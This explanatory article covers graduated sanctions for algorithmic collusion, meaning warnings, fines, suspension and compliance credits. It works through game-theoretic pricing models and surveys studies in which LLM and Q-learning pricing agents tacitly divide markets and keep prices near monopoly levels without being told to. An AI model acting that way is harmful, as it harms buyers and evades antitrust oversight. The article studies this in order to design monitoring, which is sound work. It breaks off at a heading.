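# Graduated sanctions for algorithmic collusion: warnings, fines, suspension and compliance credits

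## How automated sellers collude, and what a graduated response is

Algorithmic collusion occurs when automated sellers reach prices, quantities or market shares that resemble a cartel's, with or without an agreement between the firms that own them. Airlines and hotels have used pricing software for decades. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) cites a count in which more than a third of the vendors behind some 1,600 best-selling Amazon items had automated their prices by 2015. Older programs followed rules that people wrote. Newer ones work out their own pricing by trial and error or, where a large language model (LLM) sets the price, by reasoning over a text record of the market. If such programs settle on high prices by themselves, buyers pay cartel prices, and investigators have no meetings or emails to find as evidence.

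One proposed remedy is a graduated response, in which an institution monitors market data, warns sellers whose conduct looks coordinated, fines them if the pattern persists, suspends them as a last resort, and gives relief to those that go back to competing. Its usefulness depends on how much of the profit from coordination each step takes away, and how much damage the step does when the sellers were competing all along.

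Collusion can be explicit or tacit. In explicit collusion, sellers communicate, fix a price and promise to keep to it. US law has banned such deals for well over a century, as Quanta Magazine's *The Game Theory of How Algorithms Can Drive Up Prices* (2025) recounts. In tacit collusion, sellers make no promises, but each watches the others and answers price cuts with its own, so they all keep prices high because cutting them is unprofitable. Competition law mostly targets agreements and so tends to leave tacit collusion alone, which is where a monitor that works from market data might help.

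### Prices, quantities and the two benchmarks

Economists use two standard models of competition among a few sellers. In the Bertrand model, sellers post prices and buyers choose among them. If the goods are identical and no seller runs out of stock, the seller with the lowest price takes the whole market, so each gains by slightly undercutting the others until the price falls to cost. If the goods differ somewhat, a seller with a slightly higher price keeps some of its customers, and the undercutting stops while the price is still above cost. In the two-seller market that Calvano and colleagues used, where a unit costs the seller 1, it stops at about 1.47.

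In the Cournot model, sellers choose how much to produce, and the price settles at the level where buyers take the total. This fits commodities such as crude oil, coal and wholesale electricity. When one seller produces an extra unit, the price of every unit on the market falls, but that seller loses revenue only on its own units. So the sellers together produce more than would maximize their joint profit, but less than would bring the price down to cost.

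In either model, the competitive benchmark is the one-shot Nash equilibrium, the point at which no seller gains by changing its own price or quantity alone. The price at this equilibrium can still be well above cost, so it is competitive only in a loose sense. The monopoly benchmark is the set of prices or quantities that would maximise the sellers' joint profit, which in the Calvano market is a price of about 1.92. The collusion index measures the average price on a scale from 0 at the competitive benchmark to 1 at the monopoly benchmark. A price of 1.70 gives (1.70 − 1.47) / (1.92 − 1.47), or about 0.5. Several studies use the same formula with profits in place of prices. The two versions usually agree, but they diverge when sellers price above the monopoly level, because the price index then rises above 1 while profits fall.

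### A market with two firms and two products

*Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (Lin, Ojha and colleagues, 2024) puts LLM agents in a Cournot market small enough to solve by hand. Two firms sell two products, A and B. The price of each product is 100 minus half of its total output. Firm 1 makes A at a unit cost of 40 and B at 50, firm 2 has the reverse costs, and neither can make more than 100 units across both products.

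In the competitive benchmark for product A, firm 1 produces $q_1$ and firm 2 produces $q_2$. Firm 1's profit is $(100 - (q_1+q_2)/2 - 40)\,q_1$, which is largest at $q_1 = 60 - q_2/2$. Firm 2 has a cost of 50, so its profit is largest at $q_2 = 50 - q_1/2$. Solving the two equations gives $q_1 = 46.67$ and $q_2 = 26.67$, for a total output of 73.33 and a price of 63.33. Firm 1 makes a margin of 23.33 on each unit of A, for a profit of 1,089. The firms' costs are swapped for product B, so firm 1 sells 26.67 units at a margin of 13.33 and earns another 356. Each firm earns about 1,444 a round from the two products.

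Now suppose each firm sells only the product it makes cheaply and leaves the other to its rival, which is called market division. As the only seller of A, firm 1 earns $(60 - q/2)\,q$, which is largest at 60 units. The price is then 70 and the profit is 30 × 60 = 1,800. This is also the monopoly benchmark, since a single owner of both firms would make each product only where it is cheap to make. Each firm gains about 356 a round over competing, and a monitor has to measure any penalty against that gain.

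Why would firm 1 stay out of B? With firm 2 selling 60 units there, firm 1's best entry is 50 − 60/2 = 20 units. The price of B drops to 60, and firm 1 earns 10 × 20 = 200 on top of its 1,800. So breaking the division pays 2,000 for one round, and firm 2's profit falls to 1,200. If firm 2 answers by competing forever after, firm 1 gets 1,444 in every later round. Let the discount factor $\delta$ be the weight that a firm puts on profit one round later, relative to profit now. The division holds if

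$$\frac{1800}{1-\delta} \;\ge\; 2000 + \frac{\delta}{1-\delta}\times 1444.4$$

Multiplying through by $1-\delta$ gives $1800 \ge 2000 - 555.6\,\delta$, so $\delta$ must be at least 200/555.6 = 0.36.

| Outcome in one round | Price of A | Price of B | Firm 1 earns | Firm 2 earns | Buyers' surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive benchmark | 63.33 | 63.33 | 1,444 | 1,444 | 2,689 |
| Market division (monopoly benchmark) | 70 | 70 | 1,800 | 1,800 | 1,800 |
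| Firm 1 breaks the division | 70 | 60 | 2,000 | 1,200 | 2,500 |

Buyers' surplus is the difference between what buyers are willing to pay and what they do pay. The division reduces it by 889 a round. The firms gain 711 of that, and the other 178 goes to no one.

A threshold of 0.36 is very low. A firm could value the next round's profit at two fifths of this round's and still keep to the division, and where software reprices daily or hourly, the actual discount factor per round is close to 1. The cost gap lowers the threshold because an intruder has to sell a product that it makes at a higher cost than its rival does. If both firms had a cost of 50 in both products, the threshold would be 0.69.

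Specialisation is not itself a sign of collusion, so a monitor cannot identify collusion in this market from market shares alone. If the same two firms had competed on price, with capacity to spare, the firm with a cost of 40 would have made all the sales of its product at a price just under 50. Market shares would be the same as under the division. Only the price would differ, at about 50 under competition and 70 under the division.

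### What automated sellers have done in simulated markets

The best-known early demonstration used Q-learning, a trial-and-error algorithm that keeps a running estimate of the long-run value of each action in each situation. Calvano and colleagues had pairs of Q-learning sellers set prices in their Bertrand market, running 1,000 sessions for each setting. The sellers had no means of communicating and no information about demand, yet their profits ended 70 to 90 percent of the way from the competitive to the monopoly level. When the programmers made the sellers short-sighted, with a discount factor of 0.35, the figure dropped to 16 percent, roughly as the theory of tacit collusion predicts. Whether the high prices rest on retaliation is in dispute. The practical weakness was slow learning. At one typical setting, the sellers needed about 850,000 rounds to settle.

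LLM agents removed that obstacle. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) gave GPT-4 the same kind of market, a record of the last 100 rounds and a plain instruction to maximise long-run profit. Prices rose well above the competitive benchmark within 300 rounds. A prompt that in effect told the agent to avoid anything that "undermines profitability" led to near-monopoly profits, while one that mentioned that lower prices sell more led to smaller, still elevated, margins. To test whether fear of a price war was part of the cause, the researchers rewound the simulation and replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding one. The next price was higher by about 5 percent of the monopoly markup, a real but small effect. A repeat in February 2026 with GPT-5.2 produced an average price of 1.79, for a collusion index of about 0.7 (the median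 run was nearer 0.55).

Lin and colleagues then found market division in the two-product market above. They paired each of six models, including GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3, with an identical copy of itself for 50 rounds. In a representative GPT-4.1 run, each firm ended up as the only seller of one product, and buyers kept about 73 percent of the surplus they would have had at the competitive benchmark, compared with 67 percent under full monopoly. Many of the models divided the market, but only a few also held back enough output to raise prices and hurt buyers. The researchers didn't tell the agents to coordinate, but they did tell them in the prompt that making little or none of a product may be justified, especially when its unit cost is high. That is a fairly strong nudge toward dropping the expensive product.

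Researchers since 2025 have mostly tested how well these results hold beyond pairs of identical agents. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, found that two patient agents built on the open model DeepSeek-R1 priced 22 percent above the competitive level. Pairing a patient agent with a short-sighted one cut this markup to 10 percent, and giving one agent less data on its rival's past prices cut it to 7 percent. Both results fit the calculation above, because the division has to be worth keeping for the less patient firm too, and a firm can punish a rival's cheating only if it can see it. The markup also varied with the number of sellers, rising to 36 percent with three, then falling to 11 percent with four and 3 percent with five.

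It is less clear that one can simply instruct an LLM to be impatient. Fish and colleagues told their agents that profit received sooner is always preferable to profit received later, and the average price barely moved, from 1.689 to 1.685. Keppo and colleagues instead changed the time horizon over which agents were to maximise profit, and pairs of short-sighted agents set competitive prices. The results may differ because a vague preference for early profit is too weak an instruction, or because the models differ.

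Models differ in how much they collude. In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Lee (2026) ran markets of four sellers using the cheapest models from four providers, with reasoning set to the minimum. All-Claude markets captured 79 percent of the available gain in profit over competition and all-Gemini markets 72 percent, so collusion is possible with four sellers. All-DeepSeek markets captured 24 percent. All-GPT markets captured none, because their prices drifted above the monopoly level and never settled. Mixing models did not reduce collusion on average; the level depended on which models were in the mix. The seller that pulled the price up also tended to earn less than those that followed just below it, so a monitor that fines whoever raises the price first would tend to fine a seller that gained less.

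Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, attribute much of the difference to how a firm sets up its agent. They used identical goods, the harshest form of Bertrand competition, in which most conventional learning algorithms end up pricing near cost. LLM agents that saw the raw history, including rivals' prices, and set a price every round still kept prices high. Agents that worked from summaries and revised their pricing only every 25 or 50 rounds gradually lowered prices to the competitive level. Further tests with differentiated goods suggested that the information the agent receives is the main cause, but each variant had only five runs, and results varied widely between runs.

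*Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) considers and rejects a more general objection, that the collusion may be an artefact of stylised experiments and may never occur in markets with many firms or fast-changing conditions. The evidence so far gives this objection some support. In *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, Garra (2026) repeated the Fish experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1 and found the same effect of wording at a lower level. With the first prompt, 76 percent of runs ended above the competitive price, but with the second only 29 percent did, and the average price was below the competitive level. So LLM sellers can reach cartel-like prices without anyone asking them to, and often do in small markets where they can see each other's prices, but not reliably enough for a monitor to presume guilt.

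### The four instruments, and two ways to be wrong

In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) built a graduated response for the two-product market. It is a public set of rules that lists the sanctions, the evidence that triggers them and the ways back to good standing. Such a fixed sequence of sanctions is called a sanction ladder, and this one uses four instruments.

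- A **warning** tells a seller that its conduct looks coordinated and what will follow if that continues. It takes no money.
- A **fine** takes money, either a fixed sum or one that grows with the overcharge or with repetition.
- A **suspension** removes a seller from the market, or removes its freedom to set prices, for a fixed period.
- A **compliance credit** reduces a present or future penalty in return for a measured return to competitive conduct. (In law, a firm can sometimes earn similar relief by running a compliance programme.)

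These responses differ in how fully a monitor can undo them. It can easily withdraw a warning. It can refund a fine with interest, but that doesn't compensate a seller for having priced too cautiously in the meantime or left the market. A credit is easy to cancel while it is still a promise about future penalties, but much harder to take back once the monitor has forgiven a fine.

Suspension is the only one of the sanctions that nobody can reverse, and it harms buyers as well as the seller. If firm 1 is removed from the two-product market for a round, firm 2 has both products to itself and, with 100 units of capacity, does best by making 45 of A and 55 of B. Prices rise to 77.50 and 72.50, both higher than under the division. Buyers' surplus falls to about 1,263, and firm 2, which may well have been the other cartel member, earns 3,025. With only two sellers, full removal hurts buyers more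 than the collusion did for as long as it lasts, though the problem shrinks when there are many sellers. A milder form of suspension, which lets the seller keep trading but takes away its control over price, avoids this harm if the monitor can choose a sensible price or quantity.

A monitor needs a detector, which is a rule or statistical test that uses market data to identify probable coordination. Any detector will sometimes flag sellers that are competing (a false positive) and sometimes miss sellers that are coordinating (a false negative). Requiring stronger evidence reduces false positives but increases false negatives.

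Sanctions triggered by high prices can produce false positives. *AI agents in Algorithmic Electricity Markets* (2026) reports bids well above the competitive level in several scenarios of a simulated power market. In two of them, the bidders' behaviour was consistent with tacit collusion, at least in part. In another, the bidders did not punish each other for undercutting, and the likelier explanation was structural market power, which comes from a bidder's position on the grid. The price level alone could not distinguish these cases, and a fine in the last one would probably have punished bidders who were not colluding.

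In the two-product market, a false negative costs buyers 889 for every round that the market division continues. A mistaken warning costs them next to nothing, but wrongly removing firm 1 from a competitive market for one round costs them about 1,426, as much as 1.6 rounds of undetected division, and firm 1 loses its 1,444. This difference is the main argument for escalating slowly, since a monitor can act on weak evidence when the action is reversible but should otherwise wait for better evidence. The argument against is that real colluders each keep an extra 356 for every round they spend under the milder sanctions.

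## Economic theory: when a warning or a small first fine makes sense

The economic theory of penalties starts from a rule that Gary Becker formalized in 1968. A firm breaks the law if its gain from doing so exceeds the expected penalty, which is the penalty times the chance of having to pay it. By this rule, a warning should deter nobody because it takes no money, and a small first fine should deter only firms with little to gain. Regulators routinely issue warnings anyway, and economists have proposed several justifications, most of which depend on either the firm or the regulator making mistakes.

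### What a fine has to achieve in the two-product market

In the two-product market, each firm earns 1,800 a round under market division and 1,444 when both firms compete. Suppose a fine takes a share $f$ of a firm's profit for the round, and lands in a share $p$ of the rounds in which the firms collude. Colluding then earns $1800(1-fp)$ a round on average, and it stops being worthwhile once

$$1800(1-fp) \le 1444.4, \quad \text{that is,} \quad fp \ge 0.198$$

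A fine of 35 percent of the round's profit must be imposed in 56 percent of collusive rounds, a 75 percent fine in 26 percent of them, and a 100 percent fine in 20 percent.

Those figures assume that the monitor never fines a firm that is competing. Polinsky and Shavell (2005), in *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law*, show that fining the innocent weakens deterrence, because someone who may be fined anyway has less to lose by offending. Let $d$ be the chance that the authority investigates someone and $F$ a fixed fine. If an investigated person escapes the fine with probability $\varepsilon_A$ when guilty and has to pay it with probability $\varepsilon_C$ when innocent, people offend when their gain exceeds $(1-\varepsilon_A-\varepsilon_C)\,dF$. The same increase in either error probability therefore weakens deterrence by the same amount.

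In the two-product market the fine is a share of profit, and competing firms have less profit to take, so the effect is a little weaker. If the monitor wrongly fines competing firms in a share $e$ of rounds, the condition becomes

$$1800(1-fp) \le 1444.4\,(1-fe), \quad \text{that is,} \quad p \ge \frac{0.198}{f} + 0.80\,e$$

If the detector wrongly triggers a fine in 20 percent of competitive rounds, it has to trigger the 35 percent fine in about 72.5 percent of collusive rounds. Achieving both rates would require a fairly accurate detector.

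| Fine, as a share of the round's profit | Collusive rounds it must hit, no wrongful fines | Collusive rounds it must hit, 20% wrongful fines | Rounds of collusive gain that one fine takes back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | 56.4% | 72.5% | 1.8 |
| 75% | 26.3% | 42.4% | 3.8 |
| 100% | 19.8% | 35.8% | 5.1 |

The condition compares a market in which both firms collude with one in which both compete. A single firm can also break the division while its rival keeps to it, so a fine too small to meet the condition can still make collusion less stable. Suppose the expected fine is 10 percent of profit, about half of what the condition requires, and applies to rounds of division but not to the round in which a firm breaks it. The discount factor needed to sustain the division then rises from 0.36 to 0.68. That could matter among impatient sellers. It matters little where software reprices every hour,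 because the discount factor is already close to 1, and the required discount factor gets that high only when $fp$ reaches 0.198.

The condition also leaves out what the firms earned before detection, since a detector needs some rounds of data. If it needs ten, each firm has gained about 3,556 by then. A single fine of a whole round's profit takes back only half of that, and a warning takes back none. Suppose the monitor flags a quarter of collusive rounds. The first fine then arrives after four rounds on average if every flag brings a fine, and after eight if the first flag brings only a warning. The warning lets each firm keep another 1,422 and costs buyers another 3,556.

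The analysis so far assumes that firms know $f$ and $p$. Polinsky and Shavell point out that behaviour depends on the penalty people expect, which may differ from the true one, and that people may be slow to notice a change in enforcement. Warnings may therefore be useful, depending on the kind of seller. A Q-learning seller adjusts its estimates in response to profits. A warning without a fine doesn't change those estimates unless the programmers included warnings in what the algorithm observes, and even then the algorithm has to experience some fines to learn what tends to follow a warning. An LLM agent can read the warning and take the coming fine into account at once, so a warning can raise the penalty it expects without taking any money, as long as the fine really does follow.

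Polinsky and Shavell recommend fining the principal when the agent can't pay. A pricing program has no money of its own, so its owner would be fined. An owner who expects a fine can respond too, by changing the model, the prompt or the information the agent receives, all of which affected prices in the simulations.

### Flat, falling and rising fines

Repeat offenders are commonly punished more severely, but economists have had surprising difficulty justifying this. In the standard model, the best fine equals the harm divided by the probability of detection. Anyone who gains more than the harm they cause will offend and pay the fine if caught, and society is better off. A second offence does as much harm as the first, so it should carry the same fine. Miceli (2012), in *Escalating Interest in Escalating Penalties*, compares repeat offences under this model to repeat purchases of a product.

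Collusion doesn't quite fit the standard model, because there is no efficient amount of it. The division earns the two firms 711 a round and costs buyers 889, so a monitor would want to stop it altogether. But that doesn't justify rising fines either. If some fine is large enough to deter every firm that responds to fines, the monitor may as well threaten it for the first offence, since nobody has to carry out a threat that works. For this reason, fines fall from the first offence to the second in several of the models that Miceli reviews.

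Miceli's own model shows what it takes to reverse the result. Offenders can commit one offence in each of two periods. Some of them respond to penalties, and others offend whatever the penalty. Punishing people costs the authority $c$ for each unit of punishment. A severe first penalty deters everyone who can be deterred, but the authority then has to spend a lot on punishing the rest. Starting at zero saves that money, at the price of tolerating a round of offences from everybody. In the simplest case, where all deterrable offenders gain the same amount $g$ and an offence does harm $h$, the lenient start is cheaper if deterrable offenders make up less than

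$$\frac{cg}{h+cg}$$

of the population. In the two-product market, $g$ is 356 and the harm per firm is 444. If a fine of 1 costs the monitor 1 to impose, a free first offence is the cheaper policy as long as fewer than 44 percent of firms respond to penalties. If it costs 0.1, the figure falls to 7 percent. Fines on automated sellers are probably cheap to impose, so Miceli's argument supports a free first offence only when almost no seller responds to fines, and in that case there is little point in having a ladder at all.

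*A Model of Optimal Fines for Repeat Offenders* (Polinsky and Rubinfeld, 1991) makes another argument, which doesn't rely on punishment being expensive. It divides an offender's gain into a part that society accepts and an illicit part that it doesn't. A speeding driver may gain from reaching a hospital sooner, which is acceptable, or from enjoying the danger to others, which is not. The authority can't observe either part. If the acceptable part changes from one occasion to the next while the illicit part is a fixed trait, people with a large illicit gain are more likely to offend at any given time. A second offence is then evidence of a large illicit gain, and people with such a gain take a higher fine to deter.

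In their numerical example, the harm is 7,500, acceptable gains are 5,000 or 10,000, and illicit gains are 15,000 or 25,000, all equally common. If the illicit gain is a fixed trait and the acceptable gain varies, a first fine between 20,000 and 25,000 followed by a second between 30,000 and 35,000 produces social welfare of 1,875. Keeping the fine in either range for both offences produces 1,250. If the acceptable gain is fixed and the illicit gain varies, the ranking reverses, with falling fines producing 1,562, flat fines 1,250 and rising fines 625. If both gains vary, or neither does, a flat fine is best.

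Automated sellers probably resemble the first case. In the simulations, the degree of collusion depended heavily on the model and the wording of the prompt, which stay the same from round to round until the owner changes them. A high price in one round, however, could easily have an acceptable and temporary cause, such as a shortage. A second or third flag should therefore provide information about the seller that the first does not.

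Chu, Hu and Huang (2000), in *Punishing repeat offenders more severely*, justify rising penalties by the risk of wrongful conviction. If courts sometimes convict innocent people, and society counts that as a harm, it is best to punish a first conviction more lightly than a repeat, because an innocent person is unlikely to be convicted twice.

Suppose a market monitor's detector flags 56 percent of collusive rounds and 20 percent of competitive ones, and that a quarter of all markets are collusive. After one flag, the chance that the market is collusive is 48 percent, so a monitor that fined at this point would be wrong slightly more often than right. The chance rises to 72 percent after two flags in a row and 88 percent after three.

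These figures only hold if the detector's errors are independent of each other, and I would expect many of them not to be.

A firm that specialises because of its costs looks specialised in every round, and so does an electricity bidder with a strong position on the grid. A second flag on such a firm adds no evidence of collusion, but escalation would still move the firm towards the heaviest penalty because of the same mistake. Even if errors are independent, this detector would flag a competing firm about ten times over 50 rounds, so a ladder that counts flags has to let old ones expire.

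Miceli's review covers several weaker arguments. Experienced offenders may be harder to catch, which calls for higher fines, but authorities also watch known offenders more closely, which calls for lower ones. The stigma of a first conviction may itself deter, so a second offense needs a larger fine to deter as much. Polinsky and Shavell add that firms have an extra reason to comply now if being caught would raise their next fine, though this helps only where ordinary fines deter too little. Miceli concludes that no single theory, including his own, explains why escalating penalties are so widespread, and suspects it is partly because they "feel right".

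### Warnings from a regulator with a small budget

Norway's pollution authority usually sends a firm in breach of its permit a warning letter, and prosecutes only if the firm stays in breach. *The Role of Warnings in Regulation* (Nyborg and Telle, 2003) attributes this to the cost of prosecution. A regulator with a fixed budget can carry out a threat of heavy penalties against a few violators, but not against hundreds.

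In their example, 1,000 firms each have to spend 20,000 dollars a period to comply. The regulator has 100,000 dollars for prosecutions, and every dollar it spends on a case produces two dollars in fines. With ten violators, it can spend 10,000 dollars on each case and fine each firm 20,000 dollars, which equals the cost of compliance. With eleven, the fine falls below that cost, and violating is cheaper than complying. The model therefore has two stable outcomes. Either nearly everyone complies because the regulator can credibly threaten a large enough fine, or nobody does because its whole budget is spread over too many cases for the fines to deter anyone.

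Firms in the model also fail to comply 0.8 percent of the time even when their managers intend to. That makes eight violators in an average period, close to the tipping point of ten, and an 18 percent chance that the number exceeds ten. Firms expect the next fine to be as large as the last one, so after a single period with more than ten violators, they all stop complying. The regulator has less than a 5 percent chance of keeping control for 15 periods. To regain control, it would need a budget of more than 10 million dollars, enough to make the threat credible against all 1,000 firms at once.

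A warning gives a firm that breaks a rule by accident a second chance to comply, so the regulator only has to prosecute firms that fail twice. Firms do this by accident 0.0064 percent of the time. The chance that the regulator loses control in a given period falls from 0.18 to $1.7 \times 10^{-21}$. Nyborg and Telle apply the same reasoning to bad publicity, which also hurts each firm less when many firms share it.

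In the model, firms don't ignore the rule until they are warned, because the regulator inspects every firm in every period and the warning is certain to come. A firm that waited would still have to pay the full 20,000 dollars, plus the cost of proving that it had complied.

This assumption matters most, and a monitor of collusion can't meet it. Suppose proof of compliance costs 2,000 dollars and the regulator catches a violation with probability $a$. Ignoring slip-ups, a firm that waits for the warning pays $22{,}000a$ dollars on average, while one that complies at once pays 20,000 dollars, so waiting is cheaper whenever $a$ is below 91 percent. Nyborg and Telle acknowledge that their conclusions may not hold where detection is unlikely, but with these numbers their conclusions fail even where detection is quite likely.

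The argument also holds only if a firm can't easily switch compliance on and off. An environmental audit stays done for the period, but a pricing agent can change its price every round. It could keep to the division until it gets a warning, compete until the monitor clears its record, and then start again. If the monitor flags a quarter of collusive rounds, each cycle contains four rounds of division on average, worth 1,422 to each firm, and the firm never pays a fine. The obvious fix is to keep the warning on record for a long time, so that the next flag brings a fine. In Nyborg and Telle's model, by contrast, every period starts afresh.

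It's also unclear how much the budget problem that the model is meant to solve would affect an automated monitor, because software can calculate a thousand fines for about the same cost as ten. The problem would return if firms contested their fines and each case needed an investigator or a hearing.

### Warnings when the evidence may be wrong

Rousseau (2005), in *The use of warnings when intended and measured emissions differ*, considers errors in the evidence. In her example, firms may emit up to 100 tons of carbon dioxide. An inspector visits with a probability of 10 percent, or 20 percent if the firm has a violation on record, and one measurement in five is 10 percent too high. If the inspector can only issue fines, firms that can cut emissions cheaply emit only 91 tons, so that even a reading that is too high leaves them within the limit. Many others emit exactly 100 tons and sometimes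 pay a fine that they don't owe. Firms with high costs exceed the limit and risk a fine.

Suppose the inspector instead responds to a first reading between 100 and 110 tons with a warning and more frequent inspections, and fines only higher readings and repeat violations. The low-cost firms go back up to 100 tons, which saves them an expense the law did not require. Firms with medium costs go up to 110 tons, the highest level at which an accurate first reading leads only to a warning.

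Adding warnings raises social welfare from 8,693 to 9,350 euros, or by 7.6 percent, even if society attaches no cost to wrongful fines in themselves. With perfect measurement, welfare would be 11,790 euros. The result depends on the value of cleaner air, which Rousseau sets at 5 euros a ton. Above 5.67 euros, fines alone do better. At 10 euros, warnings are worth having only if society would pay more than 2,879 euros to avoid each wrongful fine. European emission permits were trading at 21 to 23 euros in November 2005, so by her own figures the case for warnings depended on a high cost of wrongful fines. The published version, *The use of warnings in the presence of errors* (Rousseau 2009), finds that warnings improve on fines alone when errors are small, but leave more violators unpunished.

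The instruments in the 2005 model never read too low. Rousseau expects the results to hold even if instruments sometimes do, provided that wrongful findings do more harm than missed violations. Whether this condition holds for collusion is an open question, since every missed round costs buyers 889 and a wrongful fine can be refunded.

Excessive caution is also less of a problem in a market than in a factory. A firm that cuts emissions too far wastes money, but a seller that prices too low in order to look competitive mostly benefits its buyers. Caution would be wasteful if the detector used market shares, because firms might then make products they are bad at making just to avoid looking specialised. The drawback of warnings that Rousseau describes applies directly to markets. If the monitor only warns sellers whose prices are a little too high, a seller that works out where the fines begin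 can price just below that point.

Her argument for repeat penalties, like Chu and colleagues', depends on errors being independent. She notes that an inspector is unlikely to measure the same compliant firm wrongly twice, which justifies fining on the second reading. That is reasonable for a faulty instrument, but much less so for a detector that misreads a firm's cost structure, because it is likely to repeat the error.

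Mungan (2013), in *Optimal Warning Strategies*, justifies warnings on the grounds that some people don't know an act is illegal, and punishing them breeds distrust of the authorities. A warning informs them without causing that distrust, but it also lets people who knew the rule go unpunished for a first offence. When the harm is moderate, the best compromise may be to fine some first offenders and warn the others, which still deters people who know the rule while punishing fewer who don't. As a law gets older and more people know it, the case for warnings weakens. Mungan assumes that the authority never convicts the innocent, so this argument is separate from Rousseau's. The argument seems weak for LLM agents, because the operator can put the rule in the prompt before the first round.

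### Marginal deterrence and the cartel's price

A better argument for a small first fine is that firms that are going to break the rule anyway may choose a milder offence if it carries a smaller fine. This effect is called marginal deterrence. If kidnapping carried the same sentence as murder, for example, a kidnapper would have less reason to spare the victim. Polinsky and Shavell show that marginal deterrence can justify setting the fine for the milder offence below the level that would otherwise be best, although more people then commit that offence.

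A firm fined 100 percent of a round's profit keeps nothing whether it charged slightly too much or the full monopoly price, so the fine gives it no reason to limit the overcharge. Starting with a 100 percent fine also leaves the monitor no harsher penalty except suspension.

Suspension is a poor substitute for a further fine. Polinsky and Shavell treat removing an offender as worthwhile as long as the harm it prevents exceeds its cost. Removing one of two sellers fails that test because buyers end up 537 a round worse off than under the division. The suspended firm loses 1,800, the same as it would under a full fine. The monitor should therefore use fines when it can collect them and suspend only firms that can't or won't pay.

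Wrongful convictions and wrongful acquittals both weaken deterrence, but Rizzolli and Saraceno (2013) explain that wrongful convictions are worse because they also incur the cost of prison. By the same reasoning, a suspension should require stronger evidence than a fine, which only moves money from one party to another.

How a fine grows with the offence also affects the price a cartel chooses. *Optimal Cartel Pricing in the Presence of an Antitrust Authority* (Harrington, 2005) models a cartel that wants to raise its price without making buyers suspicious. Bigger price changes make detection more likely, so the cartel raises its price gradually until it reaches a steady level. If it is caught, each member pays a fixed fine plus damages. The damages for each period are the overcharge (the cartel's price minus the estimated price without the cartel) times the number of units sold. They build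 up over time, although older damages become harder to prove.

Let $\pi(P)$ be a firm's profit at price $P$ and $x(P)$ the damages that it adds in one period. The steady price satisfies

$$\pi'(P) = \kappa\,x'(P), \qquad \kappa = \frac{\delta\varphi\gamma}{1-\delta\beta(1-\varphi)}$$

where $\varphi$ is the chance of detection when the price is steady, $\gamma$ is the multiple of damages that the firm has to pay, $\beta$ is the share of past damages that buyers can still prove a period later, and $\delta$ is the discount factor. In words, the cartel stops raising its price when the extra profit no longer covers the extra damages that it expects to pay.

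The fixed fine doesn't appear in this equation. Once the price has settled, raising it slightly doesn't increase the chance of detection or the size of the fixed fine, so a cartel that faces only fixed fines ends up at the monopoly price. A large enough fine can still stop the cartel from forming or slow the price rise. But if the cartel forms, only a penalty that increases with the overcharge lowers the price it eventually charges.

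Harrington also finds that penalties proportional to profit leave the steady price at the monopoly level, because a firm that keeps 65 percent of its profit does best at the same price as one that keeps all of it. So the percentage fines calculated above don't lower the price that colluding firms charge, though they can deter firms from starting to collude.

In the two-product market, the division price of product A is 70 and the competitive benchmark is 63.33. If $\kappa$ is 0.2, so that each extra unit of damages costs the firm 0.2 in expectation, Harrington's formula implies that damages measured from that benchmark lower the price to about 67.1. A lower benchmark reduces the price less. If the benchmark is 50, the price that would result from competition on price, the cartel charges about 68.8. If it is 40, the firm's own cost, damages are proportional to profit and the price returns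 to 70. The price falls less because the cartel can also reduce its damages by selling fewer units, which becomes more attractive when the overcharge per unit is large. A lower benchmark still does more to prevent a cartel from forming, because it raises total damages.

The claim that fixed fines have no effect on the long-run price is probably too strong for a market in which an automated monitor compares prices with a benchmark every round. Harrington assumes that buyers become suspicious when prices change. He rejects a model in which suspicion depends only on the price level, because the cartel's price would then jump at the start and decline afterwards, whereas real cartels in citric acid, graphite electrodes and bromine raised prices over many periods. The monitor would respond to the level as well as to changes, and Harrington notes that this gives the cartel a reason to stay somewhat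 below the monopoly price even under a fixed fine. His model also leaves out cheating among cartel members, which he takes up in a later paper. Neither limitation undermines the case for tying the fine to the overcharge.

### Relief for self-reporting and good conduct

An authority can lower the fine for offenders who report themselves while giving up almost no deterrence. In Polinsky and Shavell's example, the fine is 1,000 dollars and the chance of detection is 10 percent, so an offender expects to pay 100 dollars. If the fine for self-reporting is 99 dollars, all offenders report themselves, and offending costs them almost as much as before. The authority saves the cost of finding them. Offenders who dislike risk are also better off, and the harm may stop sooner.

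In the two-product market, a 100 percent fine imposed in a quarter of collusive rounds costs a firm 450 a round on average. A monitor could charge a firm that reports a round of collusion slightly less than 450, and colluding would still cost more than the 356 it brings in. But a firm can only report collusion it knows about. If two pricing agents divided the market by themselves, their owners may not know that anything is wrong, and they have no agreement to confess to.

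A credit for good conduct requires less of a firm, which only has to go back to competing, but it weakens deterrence more than a well-designed discount for self-reporting. If a firm can expect to win back half of a 75 percent fine, the effective fine is 37.5 percent, and it must be imposed in 53 percent of collusive rounds instead of 26 percent to deter collusion.

The refund also has to make up for the profit a firm loses by competing. Half of a 75 percent fine on a profit of 1,800 is 675. Each firm earns 356 less per round by competing than under the division, so the refund covers less than two rounds of competition. If the monitor requires ten rounds of good conduct, the refund alone won't persuade a colluding firm, although the threat of a larger fine might. If it requires only one, the firm can compete for that round, collect the refund and return to the division. A credit against future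 fines is worth most to firms that expect to be fined again.

Credits may be more useful for correcting the monitor's mistakes. A firm that was competing all along gives up nothing by continuing to compete, so it can meet a long conduct requirement that a colluding firm would find too expensive. If competing firms recovered all of their wrongful fines this way and colluding firms recovered none, the 35 percent fine would again have to be imposed in only 56 percent of collusive rounds, down from 72.5 percent. This works for random errors but doesn't help a firm whose costs make it look collusive in every round, because the detector that wrongly flagged it also decides whether it has met the conduct requirement.

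## How a monitor can tell coordination from competition

Graduated sanctions depend on accurate detection of collusion, and the main detection methods need very different data. Market screens use only prices or bids. Regret audits also need the seller's sales and a rough estimate of its costs. Retaliation tests need a way to force a price change, either in the real market or in a copy of it. With LLM agents, a monitor can also read the reasoning an agent writes before setting a price.

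### Market screens

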